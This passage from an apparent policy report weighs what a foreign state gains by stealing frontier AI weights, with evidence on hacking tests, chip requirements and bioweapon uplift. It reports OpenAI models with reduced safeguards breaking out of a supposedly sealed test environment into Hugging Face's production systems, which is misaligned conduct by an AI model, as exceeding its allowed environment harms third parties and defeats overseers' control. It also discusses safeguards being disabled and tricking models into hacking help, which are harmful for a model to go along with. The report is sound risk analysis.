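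Distillation improves the best alternative to stolen weights over time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that each new generation of American models gives Chinese developers gains that they keep. Distillation also seems to reach models that hackers haven't managed to misuse, because the only abuse of a Fable or Mythos model in Anthropic's 2026 report was a distillation case. Stopping distillation therefore makes a developer's weights more worth stealing, because it removes one of the substitutes for them.

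China is the only state commonly seen as hostile to the United States that has near-frontier models of its own. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier across five fields. The same model was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, and on the simulated company network it did worse than a model seven months older. The lag therefore varies by task, and the right figure to use depends on what the thief wants to do.

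Because Chinese developers publish most of their leading models, Russia, Iran and North Korea can use much the same models as China, but not any better ones that Chinese companies keep to themselves or share only with their own government. Their best alternative to theft is usually a Chinese open-weight model or a misused account with an American AI company. A stolen model would add at least as much to their capabilities as to China's.

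### What only possession gives

| What the state uses | Does it refuse harmful requests? | Can the original developer see the targets? | Can someone cut off access? | Does it include models withheld from sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused account | Often, though false pretexts can work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model | Not after retraining | No | No | No |
| Distilled model | Depends on how the state trains it | No, only the questions used for distillation | No | No |
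| The state's own model | Only if the state wants it to | No | No | Only its own |
| Stolen copy | Not after retraining | No | No | Yes, if the thief reaches them |

Theft is the only way for a foreign state to get a leading closed model that it can use in secret and that nobody can take away. An open-weight model already offers the same privacy and permanence. An account can give access to a more capable model, but without that privacy.

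A stolen copy would let a state use the model without leaving a record with the developer. Because the Chinese and Russian groups used Claude through Anthropic, the company could reconstruct whom they were attacking and how, and share this with authorities and some of the targets. Had the groups used a stolen copy, targets could still have caught the intrusions on their own networks, and other companies could still have exposed the methods. Microsoft described one of the Russian group's methods, which involved hotel wifi, in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its report.

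A private copy also lets an intelligence service train the model on material it would never send to a foreign company, such as its own collection of exploits or records of past break-ins. A service can do this with an open-weight model too, but it would start from a weaker one.

Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Even allied governments lost access without warning. A hostile intelligence service planning a year-long operation can't rely on access that could end this suddenly.

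A stolen copy matters most when the model has been withheld from sale. A state can't misuse a customer account or distill the model through one if the model has no customers. Open-weight models are also further behind an unreleased model than AISI's lag figure indicates, because AISI measures from one public release to another. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before release and open-weight models take another six months to match it, a state that steals it on the first day has it ten months before it could download an equivalent.

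### How many chips a copy needs

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the model and some working space. The older H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a thief would need 13 of them, which in practice means two servers.

Running a model well takes more chips than just fitting it in memory. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on 20 H200s, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Much of the extra memory goes to the text that each agent is working on, which is often long. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested hardware on coding tasks in which the average request contained about 27,000 tokens and the longest about 131,000.

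Worldwide figures allow a rough estimate for a few thousand agents. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. The range is wide because output depends on how much text each request contains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's chips at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Each H100-equivalent could therefore produce between 25 and 1,000 tokens a second.

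A state running 3,000 agents at 20 tokens a second each, the slowest speed in Artificial Analysis' test, would need 60,000 tokens a second. That takes 60 chips under Epoch's most favorable assumptions and 2,400 under its least favorable ones. The higher number is the safer guide because agents deal with long texts. Hackers may need fewer chips than that, since they don't have customers waiting and can let agents run slowly. But the leading closed models may be much larger than a trillion parameters, and a model that needed ten times as much computing for each token would require about 24,000 chips.

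AI research takes far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025 and split them about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. That is about 850,000 for research and the same number for serving, where each chip covers about 1,200 users.

China's total AI computing power is uncertain, but two estimates from Epoch AI both imply about 2 million H100-equivalents. *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of what the country has. Epoch also finds that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, or about 2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents.

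| Use of a stolen model | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy with a trillion parameters | About 8 | Less than 0.001% |
| Running 3,000 agents | 60 to 2,400 | At most 0.12% |
| Running 3,000 agents on a model ten times as demanding | 600 to 24,000 | At most 1.2% |
| Serving 100 million people at OpenAI's ratio | About 85,000 | About 4% |
| AI research on the scale of OpenAI's in 2025 | About 850,000 | About 43% |

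These numbers could be off by a factor of several, but that would not change the conclusion, because research at OpenAI's scale needs at least 350 times as many chips as running 3,000 agents does.

### How far export controls protect

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. These export controls work best against the uses of a stolen model that need the most chips. China would have to commit more than two-fifths of its computing power to one project to match OpenAI's 2025 research effort, and by then OpenAI's effort would have grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Chinese factories can't make up the difference soon, as Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

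A stolen model could speed up Chinese research despite export controls on chips, because a smaller effort can still make progress and the government could force companies to pool their chips. The controls limit the size of the gain, and they also limit the size of a commercial service. China could run a service for 100 million people, but one for a billion would take about as many chips as OpenAI's research.

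The export controls give China's targets almost no protection against a few thousand hacking agents. Epoch's lowest estimate for smuggling into China is 290,000 H100-equivalents, more than a hundred times the 2,400 that the agents would need. Many AI chips in China also sit unused. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that only about 20 percent are running at a given moment, although it calls the figure contested. Some chip sales to China are also legal. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a US licensing policy for exports of the H200, eight of which can hold a trillion-parameter model.

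Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, which Epoch AI says US rules generally permit. Rented chips are more useful for commerce and research than for espionage, because an intelligence service that put stolen weights on a foreign company's servers would risk exposing the theft and the targets of its spying.

It is less certain that poorer states could run many copies. According to Epoch, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves 18 percent for all other countries. No comparable public estimate exists for Russia, Iran or North Korea. All three could surely get the single server needed to run one copy. Running 3,000 agents might take 300 servers, which would be a major purchase for a sanctioned government, and controls could delay it or limit the number of agents. The government could also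 start with 30 servers and 300 agents. OpenAI's data centers drew about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. At the same power per chip, the 2,400 chips in 300 servers would use less than 3 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary data center.

The protection also weakens as hardware and software improve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power supported almost 1.8 times as many agents. States with old chips get only part of this gain. Artificial Analysis found that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support many more agents than the previous generation, but that better software also made a large difference on the same hardware.

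In the formula, export controls increase what China would gain from a theft, because they make it harder for China to train good models. This lowers the quality of its best alternative and lengthens the time that alternative needs to catch up. The controls also reduce the harm China can do with its own models, so this side effect isn't an argument against them. But a government that relies on them has more reason to protect weights, because a thief skips the training that the controls make difficult.

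### Operators, tooling and upkeep

To carry out an attack, a state with the weights and the chips to run them still needs people to choose targets, judge whether a risk is worth taking and check what the model reports. In the 2025 campaign, people did 10 to 20 percent of the work, and they had to check Claude's output because it made things up. A state without experienced hackers would get less from the same copy than a state that has them, although newer models may need less supervision.

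The tooling is easier to find. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs for testing security and wrote its own software to connect them to Claude. Anthropic reports that publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI now do much of what that software did. For uses other than hacking, a state may need tools it can't download, such as laboratory equipment or links to military databases.

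Running the model efficiently takes separate engineering work. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, engineers at many companies worked out how to run it faster, and Artificial Analysis saw improvements almost daily. A thief would get no such outside help with a stolen closed model. The thief's own engineers would have to write or adapt the software, and until they did, each chip would probably run fewer agents than the estimates above assume.

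A stolen copy also gets no updates from its developer. Its training data includes nothing about software flaws or defenses that appeared after training ended, so its operators have to supply that information or train it further. The developer goes on to release better models, which defenders can use. A state that wants to keep up with those models has to steal again, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to catch it.

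## Using a stolen model for offensive cyber operations

A state's first hostile use of a stolen model would probably be hacking, which needs no laboratory or factory. Intelligence services already have targets and people to direct the work. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to leave hostile actors' goals largely unchanged but let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. How much a stolen model adds therefore depends on what the state wants from hacking and whether a shortage of skilled people limits it.

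### What states want and where they lack people

Much state hacking is espionage, like the 2025 campaign that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran with Claude Code. Some of it prepares for war. US agencies reported in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a conflict. Sabotage in peacetime is rarer, but in December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. North Korea also hacks for money, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

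| Aim | Skilled work a model could do | What would still limit the state |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Breaking into networks; translating and sorting stolen files | Staying hidden; judging what the files mean |
| Access held for a later conflict | Finding ways into many networks; checking that the access still works | Staying hidden for years |
| Sabotage | Breaking in; studying unfamiliar equipment | Knowledge of the particular plant; fear of retaliation |
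| Theft of money | Breaking into banks and exchanges; writing convincing messages | Laundering the proceeds |

A stolen model would help most with espionage and with keeping access to networks for later use, because an intelligence service has far more possible targets than hackers. RAND estimates that a top cyber nation can run more than 100 standard operations a year, which is very few compared with the number of foreign companies, ministries and utilities that might interest it. A model would help less with sabotage, because a state that could already cut off a rival's power usually refrains for fear of the response, and a model doesn't remove that fear.

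### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The most detailed public evidence about a leading model's hacking ability concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest rating for hacking is Critical. A model earns that rating if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI set out in *Path to Astra* (2026):

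- The model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- The model can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In a hardened system, the owner has fixed the usual weaknesses. The two conditions correspond to the work of two experts in an intelligence service, the researcher who finds flaws and the operator who gets through a network.

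OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, one step below Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which the best American models in July achieved the most serious kind of exploit about half the time. This score may overstate Astra's ability, because the flaws were public and its training data could have included them. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in the same part of Chrome that had become public more recently. On this version, Astra achieved the most serious kind of exploit far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. It also discovered two zero-days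 during the test and used them in an exploit.

Human experts then led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and turned them into a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do the work of a skilled vulnerability researcher, but weaker evidence that it meets the first condition as worded, which requires "many" critical systems and no human intervention. The evidence covers only one browser and one operating system, and experts led those assessments.

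OpenAI also gave Astra to the security firm Irregular for testing. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses current software and devices with no planted flaws or prepared route to success.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and devices: all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
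| Elite | None | None |
| Multi-stage attacks: average success | 27% | 59% |
| Avoiding detection: average success | 51% | 52% |

One of Astra's zero-days was in a widely used database program. It let an attacker who could reach the database over a network run commands on the server and read its data. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages it only had permission to read.

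The last row of the table matters more to a spy agency than to a criminal. Astra was much better than its predecessor at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. A gang that wants a ransom can announce itself once it has locked the files, but a spy agency that wants to read a ministry's mail for three years has to stay hidden the whole time. Espionage and maintaining access may therefore still need experienced people, even if a model finds the way in.

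Irregular also concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with a rating that requires success against hardened ones. The difference may come from the choice of targets, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning, or from the help that OpenAI's experts gave. Irregular may also have underestimated the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the company's and its partners' evaluations a lower bound, because more training, longer runs or better supporting software could bring out more ability. An intelligence service with a stolen copy could spend months on those improvements.

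The better a company protects its service against misuse, the more a state gains by stealing the model instead of using it through a false account. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to approved users. The refusals and the access limit make a false account less useful to a state, but neither would restrain a stolen copy for long.

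### AISI's hardest network

OpenAI had its own reasons to call Astra powerful, and *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that AI developers may spread some alarm about their products to attract investment. AISI has since supplied separate evidence for the second condition. On 1 December 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports a test on the hardest simulated network it had built.

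Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike in AISI's earlier networks, the builders left no weak route for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the purpose was to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself.

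| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

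AISI described the models' work as "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its test networks before. This goes further than the 2025 espionage campaign, where human operators supplied the software and the tools, which were mostly standard.

Models improved quickly. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's smaller and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, two models completed a much harder network on every attempt.

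Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as a thief would. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that they effectively started in the position of an attacker with a foothold in the network. AISI plans separate tests that start outside the network and inside it.

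Other conditions may have made the test harder. The network had no real users, whom attackers often trick into giving them access, and it was smaller than most company networks, so it had fewer weaknesses to find. AISI considers the result a lower bound.

### The price of 10,000 attempts

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 10,000 runs like these would cost about $1.7 million, roughly a sixth of the largest budget RAND allows for a single standard operation by a leading state. The actual total could be higher, because a few very expensive runs could raise the average cost above the median. A thief would pay for chips and electricity instead of OpenAI's prices.

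Time matters as much as money. 10,000 runs of 15.4 hours each take 154,000 hours. Working at the same speed, 77 human experts would need a year. A state that could run 3,000 copies at once would finish in a little over two days, assuming each run needs one agent and the stolen copy works as fast as OpenAI's.

AISI's models attacked the same network, Zero Energy, in every run, so their 12 successes in 12 runs are good evidence that they can breach that network but little evidence of how many others they could breach. The result therefore does not establish that $1.7 million would buy access to 10,000 companies. Even for Zero Energy, the sample is small. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

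A real attacker also starts outside the target's network and needs a first foothold. If the target has security staff, the attacker has to avoid them or finish before they respond. After breaking in, it still has to keep its access or do damage, and AISI did not test whether the models could do either. Attacking at scale adds another risk, because when one target notices an intrusion and shares the details, others can look for the same signs. A state that attacks thousands of organizations in a week may therefore lose more access than it gains.

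Each attempt costs so little that an attacker could fail nearly every time and still find the effort worthwhile. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, 10,000 attempts would produce 100 break-ins at $16,800 each. That is very little to pay for a foreign ministry's correspondence or a way into a power company. A state would probably use such attempts on targets where exposure would do it little harm, and assign its best people to the few where secrecy matters most.

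There is also some evidence from real targets. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, in what the company believed was a sealed test environment, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the models obtained passwords or similar credentials and found a previously unknown flaw along the way. Astra was not involved. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. These incidents show that a model can break into real companies' systems, but nobody had set out to measure how often it would fail.

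### What happened to stolen American hacking tools

States have stolen or copied each other's hacking tools before. In the best-known case, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of tools in April 2017 that researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed the update.

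In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue, a leaked exploit, to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russia's military intelligence service released NotPetya, which used EternalBlue and another exploit from the same leak. The attack targeted Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

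Chinese groups had obtained American tools earlier and with less publicity. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye had used a version of one of the NSA tools since at least March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool after observing an American attack. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, concluded that a Chinese group known as APT31 had cloned an American exploit for Windows in 2014 and used the clone, called Jian, from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017.

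These cases are good evidence that states will use a stolen cyber weapon against third countries as well as against its maker. They also show that a careful thief can go unnoticed for years, since the public learned of Jian about seven years after APT31 made it.

The comparison understates the danger of a stolen model in one way. EternalBlue exploited one set of flaws, and it stopped working on each computer once the owner installed Microsoft's patch. A patch would also stop any single exploit written by a stolen copy of Astra, but the model could keep looking for other flaws, in the same program or a different one, for as long as its operators ran it.

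In other ways, a stolen model spreads less easily than a stolen exploit. Buckeye may have been able to rebuild an American tool because networks attacked with the tool recorded it in use. The victim of an attack made with a stolen model sees the attack and perhaps the exploit, but learns almost nothing about the model's weights. Once the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue, anyone with an ordinary computer could use it, whereas running a leading model requires a server full of expensive chips. The main risk after a theft is therefore long, secret use by one state, unless that state sells the copy or loses control of it.

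### States that already have expert hackers

A skeptic could say that the states best able to steal Astra need it least, because their hackers can already break into hardened systems and Astra can't. China, Russia and the United States employ some of the world's best hackers, and Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges.

Jian is a reason to doubt this. China had capable hackers of its own in 2014, yet APT31 still copied an American exploit and used it for about two years. Skilled services want more tools than their people can make, because finding a serious flaw takes an expert a long time and a single patch can make the resulting exploit useless. A model that finds flaws continuously would let the same experts choose among many exploits, use them more freely and replace them faster. It would also handle routine break-ins, leaving the experts free to work on targets that only they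 can reach.

A copy could give states with fewer experts abilities they don't have. North Korea and Iran have experienced hackers but fewer of them than China, and smaller states may have hardly any. But a state without good hackers is less likely to steal weights from a leading developer. It would more likely get them by bribing an employee, buying them from another government or breaking into a less careful company that hosts them. So the states that would gain most from a copy are less likely to get one, and in the formula for added harm a high *S* − *B* comes with a low *p*.

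How much any of these states would gain also depends on the target. A state doesn't need a stolen model to rob companies with weakly defended networks, because the alternatives are already good. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

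In August, *Sovereign by necessity?* could still say that AI did not create access where an organization's basic security was sound. Both Astra models have since got through Zero Energy, a hardened network that followed many good security practices. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model from July, failed every time. AISI has not published results for open-weight models on this network, but the best of them would probably fail too.

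If the four-to-seven-month lag reported by AISI also applied here, open-weight models would match the first Astra between January and April 2027, though it could well take longer. Until they do, a stolen Astra would give a state a way into hardened networks that no open-weight model offers, but it would help much less against poorly protected ones.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use a model to find the same flaws that an attacker could find with it. They can also start earlier, because the developer can search for flaws before it releases the model and report them to the companies that can fix them. OpenAI was doing this with the two zero-days that Astra found during testing. If defenders have already used the model to fix the most important software, a thief who steals it later will find fewer flaws there to exploit.

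Defenders are finding and fixing more flaws than before. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

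That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that defenders are winning. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks on old weaknesses that organizations could already have fixed. A patch count also measures only what software makers have written, and a computer stays vulnerable until its owner installs the patch. WannaCry spread eight weeks after Microsoft released the fix. Faster discovery can make installation delays worse for a while, since an organization that struggled to install 20 patches a month may now face 200.

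An attacker also needs fewer successes than a defender. Suppose a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and its owner has a 90 percent chance of fixing each in time. The chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the owner's chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99 percent, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 10 percent. The example uses invented numbers and assumes the flaws are independent, but it shows why finding most flaws first is much weaker protection than it sounds. Additional layers of defense help because they stop one missed flaw from giving an attacker the whole network.

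Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI favors attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely. A company has to make sure an automated fix doesn't break its systems, while an intruder cares much less about breaking them. Safeguards widen this gap. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow some legitimate security work at first, and it gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities before other defenders, whereas a state with a stolen copy would not have had to wait for access.

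A theft before release could also erase defenders' head start, because the developer's staff and partners with early access can't check all the world's software in a few weeks.

In the long run, heavy use of such models should help defenders, because attackers cannot exploit flaws that defenders have removed. Horne blamed the present danger on flaws that organizations have "tolerated for far too long", which suggests that the stock of old flaws is large but limited. New code brings new flaws, but developers can now use these models to check it before anyone else sees it.

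That benefit arrives much sooner for some targets than for others. A browser or phone can install a fix overnight. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and some industrial equipment stays in service long after its maker has stopped supplying fixes. A state that wanted access to another country's infrastructure for a later conflict could therefore use a stolen model against many old flaws well after defenders had found them. In *Cyber chief*, a November news release, the NCSC said it expected AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

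## Using a stolen model in weapons programs and military planning

Weapons programs, unlike hacking, need materials, equipment, test sites and factories, and a state that steals a model gets none of these. The model can help only where a program lacks expertise or where its experts spend time on work the model could do.

Great powers such as China, Russia and the United States already have large arsenals and institutes staffed by weapons specialists. A state with moderate resources has universities, some industry and money for a secret program, but few people who have built the weapon it wants.

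| Use | What limits a great power | What limits a moderately resourced state | What a model could relieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Fear of retaliation and exposure | Few specialists; the need to hide the program | Part of the shortage of specialists |
| Nuclear weapons | Fear of retaliation | Lack of nuclear material; foreign governments watching for attempts to make it | Very little |
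| Conventional and autonomous weapons | Factory output; speed of development | Few engineers; imported parts; testing | Much of the software work |
| Planning and targeting | Analysts' time; quality of intelligence | Few analysts; few satellites and other sensors | Analysts' time |

### Chemical and biological weapons

Past biological weapons programs needed many skilled people. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands in a secret program that broke a treaty the country had helped to write. Iraq spent years on a much smaller program before 1991 and produced only crude weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that money, equipment and published science were not enough, because much of the necessary skill passed from person to person, and secrecy and bad management kept it from spreading.

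A model could fill part of that gap. It can search the literature, check a plan for mistakes, analyze data and answer a junior scientist's questions, but it can't supply hands-on skill or materials. A stolen copy would mostly save time for a great power, which already has senior specialists. A moderately resourced state may have no such specialists, and a copy could get its project past a stage where it would otherwise have stalled.

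Some states probably want this help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence agencies' judgment, in their annual threat assessment, that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Anthropic also blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that they included state-backed research groups. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company named neither the researchers nor their institutions, and research on a dangerous disease can help develop a vaccine as well as a weapon. The cases are suggestive, but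 they don't establish that any state weapons program used Claude.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps people do laboratory biology. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Each had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI.

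Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models may have helped people grow cells, since 69 percent succeeded with them and 55 percent without, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean the models made success less likely. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

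A state program hires trained scientists who work in teams, while the participants in Hong and colleagues' study were undergraduates who weren't allowed to ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, and didn't ask participants to join the steps into a complete project. A state has to obtain the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project in secret. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old.

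It is unclear whether experienced scientists would gain more or less from AI than the beginners did. They may need no help with the tasks that defeated the beginners. On harder problems they may gain more, because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason trained researchers have worked faster with AI in other studies.

To estimate how much a stolen model would help a state, researchers could give teams of experienced scientists a harmless research problem to work on for several months. Some teams would use a leading closed model and others the best open-weight model. The difference in their results would approximate what a state gains from the theft, which a comparison with internet search can't measure. Researchers could choose the problem by looking at where past state programs got stuck. Intelligence about whether weapons laboratories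 already use AI would also help, but governments rarely publish it.

### Anthropic's judgements on its 2026 models

Anthropic sets two thresholds for AI models' ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

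In 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It judged Opus 5 the same way in July, and Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty" about whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the higher threshold. Anthropic thought the weaker Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

No model had reached the higher threshold in these judgements, but Anthropic found Mythos 5 a much less clear case than earlier models and thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A thief would have it without safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programs, which almost any government could afford. Even the earlier Mythos Preview could save experts substantial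 time, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of that model.

Anthropic once had a threshold that dealt more directly with states. It concerned raising a "second-tier" state biological weapons program to the level of a first-tier one, according to a blog post on the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) that quotes part of the definition. Anthropic has since dropped that wording, so none of its 2026 judgements directly covers how much a model would help an existing state program.

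The nearest evidence is an exercise with expert teams, described in the Mythos 5.2 system card and quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5.

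If 16 hours is two working days, the teams did this work seven or eight times as fast with the model. But graders scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to misidentify minor variations on existing work as new ideas. A state with good scientists and a laboratory would still benefit from faster reading and data analysis, and the model's bad judgement would matter less because the state's own experts could correct it.

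Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the higher threshold, but doubts that these methods would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on exercises with people, and that the newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher threshold dated from May. Anthropic's policy also measures a model against what people could do with only 2023's AI, so Kimi K3 may already provide some of the help that counts toward the threshold.

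### Nuclear weapons

The main obstacle for a state seeking its first nuclear weapon is getting enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either requires large plants, controlled equipment and usually years of work. Inspectors, spies and satellite analysts look for signs of all this, and discovery can end the project. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025.

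Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has long been a smaller obstacle than producing the material for one. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and it judged their design credible. Libya bought a weapon design and enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but was still far from a bomb when it gave up the effort in 2003. A stolen model would have given Libya more of the expertise it lacked, but not a working enrichment plant.

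A model might help more with a program's supporting tasks, such as running industrial equipment or getting goods past export controls. In one case from Anthropic's September report on misuse, someone in Russia used Claude to source dual-use goods for defense customers. A government under sanctions could use a private copy to find suppliers and prepare paperwork for front companies. That could speed up a nuclear program, but probably not enough to be a main reason for guarding a model. There is less public evidence here than for biology, partly because governments classify so much of the subject.

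### Rockets, drones and other conventional weapons

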